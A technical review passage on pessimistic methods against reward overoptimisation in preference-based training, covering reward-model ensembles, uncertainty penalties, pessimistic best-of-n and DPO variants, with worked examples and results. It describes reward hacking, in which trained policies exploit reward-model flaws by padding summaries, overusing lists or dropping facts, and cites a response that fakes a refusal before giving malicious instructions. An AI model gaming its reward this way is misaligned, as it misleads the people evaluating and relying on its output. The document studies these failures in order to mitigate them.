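|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| f₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Lowest reward | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

A policy-centric learner chooses z, which loses at most 0.01, and randomising cannot improve on it. A value-centric learner finds that the best action earns 1 under both functions, so it adopts either one and chooses x or y, losing a full point if it adopts the wrong function. A policy trained on the fitted reward has the same problem if that reward is f₁ or f₂. Maximising either function alone never leads to z, although maximising their average would.

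Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm that recovers this kind of caution from a set of plausible Q* functions. It chooses a policy, possibly randomised, to limit the worst shortfall from each function's best policy, and gives less weight to functions whose best policies the data cover poorly. In this example, it chooses z, and its bound on the loss is 0.01, compared with 1 for the value-centric rule.

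With preference data, whether the maximin rule selects z also depends on the reference policy. The rule selects z if the reference chooses each action a third of the time. If the reference always chooses x, the rule selects x, because switching to z would lose 0.01 under f₁.

The two kinds of pessimism differ less when the plausible set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. If the set in the last example also contained the average of f₁ and f₂, that average would be the most pessimistic model, and z would be the best action under it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both the ellipsoid and the likelihood cut-off give convex sets when the reward is a weighted sum of features. When the set is convex, the minimax theorem implies that the maximin policy is one of the best policies for the most pessimistic reward function.

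That function may have other optimal policies that are much riskier. In the original example of responses A, B and C, with B's reward fixed at 0, the most pessimistic function in the ellipse gives both A and C a reward of 0.44. Always producing C is therefore optimal under that function, even though C's reward could be as low as −1.16. The maximin policy, which produces A about 95% of the time, is also optimal, so a developer who trained a policy on that function alone would have no reason to prefer the maximin policy to always producing C.

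## Do reward-model ensembles and pessimistic reward models work?

Searching the plausible set for the worst reward function is impractical when reward functions are large neural networks, so developers use methods that take less computation. They train several reward models and distrust responses on which the models disagree, estimate uncertainty from a single model, or fine-tune one model to give pessimistic scores. Each method has reduced overoptimisation in experiments, but none reliably detects a mistake that all the available models share.

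### Several networks in place of the plausible set

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores r₁, …, r_m that m models give a response:

- **Mean:** (r₁ + … + r_m) / m
- **Minimum:** the lowest of r₁, …, r_m
- **Mean minus a variance penalty:** mean − c × (1/m) × Σ(rᵢ − mean)²

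The coefficient c sets the strength of the penalty. The combined score then replaces the fitted reward in training or in best-of-n sampling.

Suppose four models score response X at 1 and the fifth scores it at 6, while all five score response Y at 1.5. X has the higher mean, 2.0 to 1.5, because of the fifth model, but Y has the higher minimum, 1.5 to 1.0. The variance of X's scores is 4, so a variance penalty with c = 0.5 lowers X to 0, below every individual score. With c = 0.1, X scores 1.6 and still ranks above Y. The right c also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling all the scores doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

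Coste and colleagues argue that using the ensemble's minimum score prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. This condition only makes the minimum a lower bound on the true reward, so training could raise the minimum from −5 to 0 while the true reward falls from 3 to 1.

Taking the minimum over five networks for each response differs from the maximin rule in two ways, with opposite effects. The first is that five networks rarely include a reward function at the edge of the plausible set, so the minimum is too optimistic. In the three-response example, C's reward could be as low as −1.16, which is 1.96 standard errors below its fitted value. If five models' scores for C were independent normal draws with that standard error, their minimum would average only 1.16 standard errors below the fitted value, or −0.24. If the true reward were another draw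 from the same distribution, it would lie below all five scores for one response in six, and optimisation favours those responses.

The minimum is also too pessimistic, because it can use a different model for every response. If a fixed policy answers 1,000 prompts and each model's errors are independent across prompts, the response-by-response minimum over five models lowers the policy's score by 1.16 standard errors on average. Averaging each model's scores over the prompts first cancels most of the error, so the lowest of the five averages is only about 0.04 standard errors below the fitted value. Errors that affect many prompts in the same direction, such as a bias towards long answers, do not cancel, so the maximin rule penalises mainly those.

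### Early results

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

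They ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500. With the 44-million-parameter models, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The gold score never declined with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy. The standard formula for best-of-n gives a KL divergence of 8.4 at n = 12,500. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this formula is only an upper bound, so the true divergence may be smaller. The same applies to the earlier figures for best-of-32 and best-of-256.

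Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

The variance penalty apparently helped by making the policy less likely to produce responses that some of the models overrated. With noisy labels, training on the mean raised the variance between the models' scores about 2.5 times, whereas training with the penalty raised it by only about 20%. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth model added little.

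These results are encouraging where errors come from limited or noisy data. They provide less evidence about mistakes in modelling human judgement, because the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results.

### Mistakes that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences in two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared ensembles whose five members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained network and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. The pretraining seed affects the network's initial parameters and the sample of text it is pretrained on.

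In one test of how much a shared pretraining run matters, a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, and other models then scored its choices. The first model's own scores for them averaged 2.88, compared with 2.63 for models from the same pretraining run and 2.35 for models from other runs. If the last figure is the most accurate, scores from models that share a pretraining run reveal only about half of the overrating. The choices were still much better than random summaries, which scored 0.67.

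The table shows how often responses chosen by best-of-n beat those of the starting policy, according to a larger reward model. The reward models used to choose responses all had 3 billion parameters.

| Reward used to choose | Summaries (n = 64) | Assistant replies (n = 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
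| Different pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed, and the mean beat the minimum in every pairing. But with the smallest models, the minimum did slightly better than the mean on summaries. The minimum probably performed better in the work of Coste and colleagues because their reward models were smaller, their labels noisier and their n much larger, all of which make one model's errors easier to exploit.

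In reinforcement learning, ensemble diversity mattered most when the reward models were small. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to write assistant replies using 220-million-parameter reward models. When they lowered the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025, the larger model's score for the resulting policy fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble that varied the fine-tuning seed, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with one that varied the pretraining seed. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the same change raised all three scores.

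The larger model was trained on the same preferences as the models it evaluated, so it may have shared some of their errors. Evaluation with a separate language model, PaLM 2, showed more overoptimisation in the reinforcement-learning runs.

Even the most diverse ensembles did not prevent some obvious failures. Lists made up about 8% of assistant replies in the preference data, but about half of replies after training on an ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. Training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary with less information contains fewer mistakes. All the models in each ensemble rewarded these changes, so taking the minimum reward or penalising the variance would not have prevented them.

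Adding more models of the same kind would not have helped much either. If each model's error has variance s², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, then the error of their mean has variance

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6s², and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5s². This would also explain why a fifth model added so little for Coste and colleagues.

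Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a similar result for the policy itself. Suppose a training procedure produces m reward models independently, and a policy exactly maximises their mean under a KL penalty. As m grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the procedure's average reward function, with an expected difference of order 1/√m. The ensemble therefore removes the problem if the average function equals the true reward, but the policy acquires any bias the average function contains.

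The theorem shows what averaging converges to, but not how many models are enough. Its constant can be as large as e^(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest absolute reward and β is the KL coefficient. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 5 billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run any ensemble experiments.

### Estimating uncertainty from one model

An ensemble needs several reward models in memory during training. AdvPO needs only one, because it estimates uncertainty from the last layer. For a response with last-layer representation e, Zhang and colleagues define the uncertainty as

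b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where b is again the radius of the confidence region and M summarises the preference data. The estimate is large for responses unlike those data. M needs inverting only once, so each estimate is cheap. The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and adds an unspecified constant to the error bound, so for a real network the estimate is closer to a ranking of responses by familiarity than a calibrated interval.

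Zhang and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimate on a 7-billion-parameter reward model, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The estimate rose as the gap between the fitted reward and the gold score widened. On summaries, disagreement among three or five 3-billion-parameter models tracked this gap less closely than the estimate did.

They then trained policies on human preferences. People and GPT-4 together judged the responses, with the following results for AdvPO:

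| Opponent | Assistant dialogues: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75.0% / 18.0% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55.0% / 39.0% |
| Last-layer penalty on each response | 36.0% / 24.5% | 67.0% / 30.0% |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 43.0% / 30.5% | 77.0% / 20.0% |

The second row gives the clearest estimate of what caution contributes. PPO with reference responses subtracts the reference reward, as AdvPO does, but uses the fitted reward without a worst case. With one fixed reward function, this subtraction does not change which policy is best, so any improvement over ordinary PPO must come from easier training. On summaries, AdvPO's advantage over this method was much smaller than its advantage over ordinary PPO. The comparison with the ensemble is less informative because each model in the ensemble was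 smaller.

If the learned representation does not distinguish a detailed answer from a padded one, AdvPO's uncertainty estimate cannot distinguish them either. An ensemble of reward models with different pretraining seeds can partly reveal this kind of error.

Miao and colleagues also use a single model, but they penalise responses that lie far from the starting policy's usual ones. They train the reward model to discard information that does not help predict preferences. The penalty is the response's Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in each direction relative to how much the starting policy's responses vary in that direction. They prove that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective within the model's internal representation. A related diagnostic counts outliers at the 1% level, so it should flag about 1% of responses even from a harmless policy.

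The drawback is that the starting policy's responses may differ from those in the preference data. The penalty would be large for a style of answer that the starting policy rarely produced, even if people had compared answers in that style thousands of times.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, looks for the reward function that solves

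min over r, max over π of [J(π, r) − J(π_ref, r) − η × log-likelihood of r],

where π ranges over best-of-n policies that all sample from the same base policy. The weight η keeps the reward function consistent with the comparisons. Apart from the restriction to best-of-n policies, this is the relaxed objective of Zhan and colleagues with the order of the maximum and minimum reversed.

The restriction makes the inner maximum easy to solve. No way of choosing among n responses gives a higher average reward under r than always taking the one that r scores highest. PET therefore needs no separate policy training while it adjusts the reward model:

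1. Fit a reward model to the comparisons in the usual way.
2. For each prompt, sample n responses from the base policy and keep the one with the highest current reward.
3. Update the reward model to lower the reward of the kept responses, raise the reward of reference responses, and continue to fit the comparisons.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then train a policy on the final reward model, without a KL penalty.

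PET is an example of value-centric pessimism, so a policy can be optimal for the most pessimistic reward function and still be much riskier than the maximin policy, as in the three-response example.

The guarantee for PET assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, that all rewards lie between −R and R, and that training finds the exact solution. Given N comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best-of-n policy for the pessimistic reward falls short of a comparison policy π by at most

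(1 + e^R)² × (C(π)² + 1) × √(6 log(S/δ)) / (4√N).

S measures the size of the reward class, and C(π) is the concentrability coefficient. In the three-response example, the factor C(π)² + 1 is about 2 for the policy that always produces A and 27 for the policy that always produces C.

The comparison policy must also be a best-of-n policy with the same n and the same base policy. Xu and colleagues used n = 64 to train the reward model, which limits the best-of-n policy's KL divergence from the base policy to about 3.2. The policies they trained with PPO moved much further from the base policy, so the theorem does not cover them. The evidence for omitting the KL penalty is therefore experimental.

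Those experiments trained policies and reward models with 1 billion parameters on the task of summarising Reddit posts. A 32-billion-parameter language model compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty in PPO | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

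Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward failed completely but training on PET's pessimistic reward worked, so PET prevented severe overoptimisation. However, the best PET policy was only 0.6 points ahead of the ordinary method with its usual KL penalty, and combining the pessimistic reward with a KL penalty lowered the win rate. In head-to-head comparisons, the PET policy won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time, depending on the opponent.

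PET made a larger difference to best-of-n sampling. For n from 16 to 128, win rates against human summaries ranged from 28.4% to 34.2% with the ordinary reward and from 36.6% to 39.2% with PET. In a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the PET policy scored 98.3%, against 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty. A known classifier defined the true reward in that task, which is simpler than judging a summary's quality.

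### Choosing among sampled responses

Developers can also apply caution when the model is in use, without changing its parameters. In best-of-n sampling, a larger n raises the chance of drawing a good response, but also of drawing one that the reward model badly overrates.

Suppose 10% of the base policy's responses are good, with true and fitted rewards of 0.8. Another 89.9% are ordinary, with true and fitted rewards of 0.5. The remaining 0.1% are flawed, with a true reward of 0 but a fitted reward of 1.

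| n | Good | Ordinary | Flawed | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 65% | 34% | 1% | 0.69 |
| 35 | 94% | 2% | 3% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0% | 63% | 0.29 |

The reward model is right about 99.9% of responses, yet best-of-1,000 is much worse than no selection at all.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general bound that shows the same trade-off. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses, and let R be the largest possible reward. For a comparison policy, let K be the average over its responses of (its probability of the response / the base policy's probability). K is 10 for a policy that produces only the good responses above. For large enough n, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most a constant times

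R × K × log(R/ε)/n + √n × ε.

The first term falls as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the comparison policy's. The second term rises because best-of-n can produce a rare response up to n times as often as the base policy, so the mean squared error can grow by a factor of up to n.

Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can have a higher worst-case loss than the lowest achievable. Its worst-case loss is of order (R × K × ε²)^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, while the lowest achievable is of order √K × ε. With R = 1, K = 10 and ε = 0.01, these are 0.10 and 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms.

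Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which achieves the better rate. It multiplies the base policy's probability of each response by

max(0, (fitted reward − t) / β),

where β sets the degree of caution and t is chosen so that the new probabilities sum to one. The algorithm estimates t from one batch of n responses. It then goes through a second batch, accepts each response with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts.

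The multiplier rises linearly with the fitted reward, so no response becomes much more than R/β times as likely as before. With a KL penalty, the multiplier rises exponentially. In the example, the pessimistic policy with β = 0.02 produces good responses 98% of the time and flawed ones 2%, for an average true reward of 0.78. With a KL penalty, no value of β gives an average above about 0.68, because any value that makes good responses common also makes flawed ones too common.

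This policy is the exact optimum under a penalty proportional to the chi-squared divergence, which equals (K − 1)/2 when K is calculated for the policy itself. The penalty is closely related to the maximin rule. Suppose the plausible set contains every function whose root-mean-square difference from the fitted reward, on the base policy's responses, is at most ε. With the base policy as the reference, a policy's worst-case gain is then

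fitted gain − ε × √(K − 1).

A policy that maximises this quantity also maximises the fitted gain minus some multiple of K − 1, so with the right β the algorithm can reach the maximin policy. In the example, ε is 0.032, and the worst-case gain is 0.18 for the pessimistic policy and −0.24 for best-of-1,000.

Once n is large enough for a given β, drawing more responses does not weaken the guarantee. In a test on school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell, while their algorithm's accuracy did not decline in the same way. The choice of β still matters, because with β = 0.001 the policy in the example would produce flawed responses 21% of the time, however many it sampled. The algorithm can also need many samples. Xu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they could generate only 64 responses per prompt, not the 8,192 used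 in the original work.

Block and a new co-author later gave a more favourable account of ordinary best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). They observe that in practice best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the pessimistic algorithm, in either quality or the number of samples needed. They measure success by win rate, the probability that a response beats one from the base policy, and the reward model's error by how often it orders two of the base policy's responses wrongly. Under these definitions, best-of-n with the right n is optimal, and the algorithm of Huang and colleagues can be arbitrarily worse than a new variant that Sriraman and Block propose.

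The new variant penalises only the part of a policy's probability that exceeds a fixed multiple of the base policy's. Its guarantee does not weaken as n grows, whereas ordinary best-of-n overoptimises when n is too large. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) analyses another alternative, Soft Best-of-N, which smooths the selection rule.

Win rate is a natural measure when people supply only comparisons, but it counts a loss the same whether the response was slightly worse or harmful. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of a response that begins with a refusal and then provides malicious instructions. This response might beat one that gives the instructions immediately, although both are unacceptable. If rare, severe failures matter most, the average true reward is the better measure, and the case for pessimism is stronger.

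## Can a policy be trained for the worst case without a separate reward model?

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) describes FREEHAND, the likelihood-based algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, as not implementable. A popular approach to offline preference data is to train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Several groups have adapted this approach to account for the worst case, some by changing a single line of the loss.

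### How a policy implies a reward

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. The best policy for a reward r multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt.

So every policy that gives some probability to each response is the best policy for some reward function, and its probabilities show which one. The unknown constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Writing h(y) for β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), the implied reward, DPO adjusts the policy to minimise the average of

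−log σ(h(preferred response) − h(other response)).

The DPO loss is the usual reward-fitting loss with the policy's implied reward in place of a reward model's score. Training needs no reinforcement learning and no new samples from the policy. In the three-response example, DPO gives the same policy as fitting a reward and then optimising it, so it relies just as heavily on four comparisons.

The implied rewards may have no finite best fit when each pair has only one label, as most pairs in real datasets do, just as they may have none when a response wins every comparison. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that the gap between the implied rewards of a pair's two responses becomes infinite for every β if no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each response's probability separately. A larger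 β only slows the approach to this solution.

The DPO loss approaches its minimum as the probability of the rejected responses approaches zero, regardless of which other responses become more likely. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with responses a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy produces them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and the data contain only one comparison, in which a is preferred to b. A policy that produces a and c half the time each minimises the loss, but its average true reward is 0.50, compared with 0.68 for the reference policy. A policy that produces c 99% of the time also minimises the loss.

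Real policies share parameters between responses, which can make the problem worse. Fisch and colleagues analyse a policy that draws each word independently. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "soup", "is", "good" and "bad", all equally likely at first. People prefer "the soup is good" to "the soup is bad", so DPO raises the weight of "good" and lowers that of "bad" equally. By the time the preferred sentence is about 400 times as likely as the rejected one, its probability has fallen from 0.16% to 0.007%, and the policy produces "good good good good" 57% of the time.

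### From the worst case to an imitation loss

Liu and colleagues start from a relaxed maximin objective like the one Zhan and colleagues suggested for practical use, and add a KL penalty:

max over π, min over r of ω × [J(π, r) − J(π_base, r) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r).

L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons, so minimising over r favours reward functions that fit the data well and give the policy a low value. A larger ω puts more weight on the low value, which makes the rule more cautious. We measure the gain against responses from the baseline policy π_base, which can differ from the π_ref in the KL penalty.

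The objective reduces to a simple loss as follows:

1. Exchange the order, so that the minimum over reward functions comes first and the maximum over policies is inside it.
2. For a fixed r, the inner maximum is the ordinary KL-penalised problem. Its solution is the exact policy π_r, and the maximum value of J(π, r) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) is β log Z, averaged over prompts, where Z is the sum that rescales the probabilities.
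3. Subtracting the baseline's reward leaves β log Z − r(x, y), averaged over baseline responses y.
4. The prompt constant in the formula for the implied reward is also β log Z. Substituting that formula cancels it and leaves −β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).
5. L(r) depends only on reward gaps, so the same substitution turns it into the DPO loss.

The reference probabilities in step 4 don't depend on the policy being trained, so we can drop them. What remains is

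DPO loss + ωβ × average of −log π(y|x) over baseline responses.

The extra term is the standard supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains the policy to imitate examples. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline and call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). Developers had already combined this loss with the preference loss for practical reasons, and the derivation explains why the combination can act as pessimism.

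The exchange in step 1 requires the reward class to be compact, which roughly means closed and bounded. It also requires that, for any two functions in the class and any weighting of them, the class contains a single function whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of the two functions' objectives for every policy. A convex class meets this second condition. Weighted sums of known features form a convex class, but the functions that a particular neural network can represent generally do not.

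When the conditions hold, the KL penalty also removes the main risk of training on only the most pessimistic reward function. The penalty gives each reward function exactly one best policy, so the best policy for the most pessimistic function is the maximin policy.

The guarantee has the same form as the one for PET, the pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues, but adds the term KL(π ‖ π_ref)/√n, where π is the comparison policy. The data must cover π but need not cover other policies.

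The three-response example shows what the imitation term does. People preferred A 70 times, B 31 times and C three times. With equal reference shares and β = 1, minimising the RPO loss gives:

| Weight ω | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 37% | 16% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 24% | 16% |
| 1 | 67% | 28% | 5% |
| Imitation only | 67% | 30% | 3% |

A small weight ω on the imitation term removes most of the unsupported preference for C. If C's true reward is 0 and A's is 0.85, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.50 at ω = 0.1. But B's share rises too, although a hundred comparisons show that B is worse than A. The imitation term copies how often each response won, and B has many wins because people compared it so often.

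Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two series of 7-billion-parameter chat models, with ω = 0.005. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56% of comparisons for one series and 54% for the other. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so its standard error is about 4 points and neither result is clearly better than an even split. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 questions, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% in one series and from 15.4% to 15.5% in the other. The preferred responses kept a much higher probability during training, but the imitation term raises that probability directly, so the increase is little evidence of quality.

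### Distilling several reward models

Fisch and colleagues bring reward models back but avoid reinforcement learning. They train a reward model on the comparisons, score pairs of responses with it once, and then train the policy so that its implied reward gaps match the model's. For a pair y₁ and y₂, the loss is

[(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) − (h(y₁) − h(y₂))]².

A finite target gap stops the implied reward from growing without limit. The pairs don't need labels, so a developer can use any responses the reward model can score. If the pairs cover every prompt and response, the policy that minimises this loss is also the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem for that reward.

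To allow for uncertainty, they replace the single reward model with a set and maximise the policy's lowest gain over the reference policy across the set, less the KL penalty. They state that the solution is whichever of the exact policies for the individual reward models is closest to the reference policy. They measure closeness by forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the new policy's.

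That result requires a convex set of reward models and can fail for a list of two. Suppose one model gives x a reward of 1 and y a reward of 0, the other swaps them, and the reference policy produces each half the time. With β = 1, the exact policy for either model produces that model's higher-reward response 73% of the time. Under the other model, its expected reward is 0.23 lower than the reference policy's, before the penalty. The reference policy therefore has a better worst case than either exact policy, so neither exact policy is the maximin policy.

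On each small batch of examples, Fisch and colleagues train the policy's implied reward to match the closest reward model in the set, and add a light forward KL penalty. They also tried adding this penalty to DPO without distillation. Apart from a constant, the resulting objective is the same as RPO with samples from the reference policy as the baseline.

Their main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts and a known length bias. An "oracle" reward model relabelled all the pairs, and the researchers then selected sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The oracle favoured the longer summary in 61% of cases where the lengths clearly differed. For the ensemble, they trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases.

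When longer summaries won half the time or less, all distillation methods scored significantly higher than DPO on the oracle reward, and the ensemble generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single model did best. DPO with only the forward KL penalty did no better than the distillation methods. On a separate set of assistant dialogues with no added bias, the ensemble's policy won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO's and lost 46.9%.

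Pessimism explains at most part of this. The policy often matched the reward model whose length bias was opposite to that of its training data, so the benefit may have come from having a less biased model available. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one training run gave no benefit. The researchers also knew that length was the problem when they built the useful ensemble, and a developer facing an unknown bias would not know what to correct for.

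### Is a KL penalty pessimistic enough?

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO's built-in KL penalty is too weak on its own. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the penalty lets the policy make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The chi-squared penalty behind the pessimistic sampling algorithm in the previous section limits the factor to roughly 11.

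A developer could fit a reward model and optimise against it with this penalty, but Huang and colleagues wanted a direct method like DPO. The chi-squared penalty alone doesn't allow this. Its best policy gives zero probability to every response whose reward is below a threshold, so the policy's probabilities no longer reveal those rewards. Adding a KL penalty keeps every probability above zero. With z = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), the implied reward under the combined penalty is

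β × (z + log z), plus a constant for the prompt.

Their method, χPO, is DPO with z + log z in place of log z, and with a cap on the implied gaps. Let K be the coverage measure from the previous section, with the reference policy as the base policy. With a suitable β, the shortfall is at most

constant × V × e^(2R) × √(K log(S/δ) / n),

where S is the number of policies in the class, V limits the implied reward gaps, and rewards range from 0 to R. The guarantee for DPO depends instead on the largest K of any policy in the class. The best β for χPO depends on K, which the developer doesn't know, and a default choice replaces √K with K. The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains the best policy under the combined penalty.

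χPO needs no convexity condition, unlike RPO. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity, DPO with an imitation loss can fail even when the data cover the comparison policy well. However, they assume that the recorded responses were drawn from the reference policy. The three-response example shows how much this matters. With β = 0.1, the two penalties give:

| Reference policy | DPO | χPO |
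|---|---|---|
| A, B and C a third each | A 7%, C 93% | A 26%, C 74% |
| Shares in the data (A 48%, B 50%, C 2%) | A 67%, C 33% | A 93%, C 7% |

When the reference policy matches the data, the responses it rarely produces are also poorly measured, and χPO penalises them heavily. But when the reference policy gives every response the same probability, the penalty doesn't reflect that C appeared in only four comparisons, so the trained policy still mostly produces C.

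The guarantee also assumes that there is a single true reward. Huang and colleagues prove that coverage of one policy can't be enough if preferences can follow any pattern, including cycles, and the aim is a policy that no other policy beats on average.

### Rare responses that win or lose by luck

Developers often train on preference data whose responses came from other models. Rashidinejad and Tian (2025), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study this case and separate two kinds of failure, both involving responses that people rarely compared. In Type I reward hacking, a poor response looks good by chance, and training makes it common. In Type II, a good response looks bad by chance, and training stops a policy that already produced it from doing so.

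Ordinary noise in people's choices is enough to cause both failures. Rashidinejad and Tian construct problems with three responses in which a single unlucky comparison misleads the policy. In the Type I problem, DPO and χPO (with β of at most 1/3) fall more than 0.15 short of the best available policy with a probability of at least 10%, however large the dataset. This happens even though the best available policy has a limited KL divergence from the initial one. The guarantee for χPO does not cover this case because the data did not come from the reference policy. In the Type II problem, DPO, RPO and χPO all make an initially optimal policy worse by more than 0.1, also with a probability of at least 10%.

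The remedy for Type I, called POWER, uses the same maximin objective as RPO but replaces the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, which favours spreading probability over many responses. POWER weights each response's term in the entropy by one over its length. Exchanging the minimum and maximum, as before, gives a loss that compares average log-probabilities per token and adds an imitation term, also averaged per token. The loss uses no reference policy. The guarantee still requires the data to cover only the comparison policy. The KL term in RPO's bound can be very large if a good policy is far from the initial one, and POWER's bound replaces it with an entropy term that grows only with the logarithm of the response length and vocabulary size. In the Type I problem, POWER finds the best policy once the weight on imitation exceeds roughly 5/n.

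POWER does not solve the Type II problem, where it loses more than 0.2. Pessimism can make this failure worse, because it lowers the score of a good response that people rarely compared. The maximin rule guarantees that the policy does no worse than the reference policy, which would help if the reference were the initial policy. But POWER measures gains against the preferred responses, so it lacks this protection.

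To restore it, Rashidinejad and Tian let the labels change during training. Each label starts at its recorded value and, after every step, moves part of the way towards the value at which its pair would stop affecting the policy. If a pair is rarely compared, its label reaches this value before the policy has changed much, so the policy keeps its initial preference. For a frequently compared pair, the policy moves faster than the label and converges to the observed win rate. The proof covers a short list of responses compared repeatedly, but most pairs in language-model data appear only once. There, any distinction between rare and frequent comparisons has to come from how training on one pair affects similar pairs.

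The combined method, POWER-DL, was tested on Llama-3-8B models in four settings. Two used existing preference data. In the other two, the initial model generated the responses and a reward model picked the best and worst. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the approximate size of each existing dataset.

| Method | Existing data (7,000 pairs) | Own responses, same prompts | Existing data (61,000 pairs) | Own responses, same prompts |
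|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.0% | 33.4% | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| DPO with imitation loss | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

χPO did far worse than DPO on existing data and slightly better on the model's own responses, which is what its assumption about the data would predict. The imitation loss beat plain DPO in only one setting out of four, so the modest gains that Liu and colleagues reported did not carry over reliably.

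POWER-DL scored highest in every column, but pessimism may not account for most of its lead over DPO. Like POWER, SimPO averages log-probabilities per token and uses no reference policy, but it has no pessimistic term. It came within about 4 points of POWER in every setting and beat it in one. Dynamic labels added 1.9 to 3.6 points to POWER's scores. On school mathematics problems, SimPO sometimes made the initial model much worse, whereas POWER-DL roughly maintained the model's accuracy or improved it by up to 7 points.

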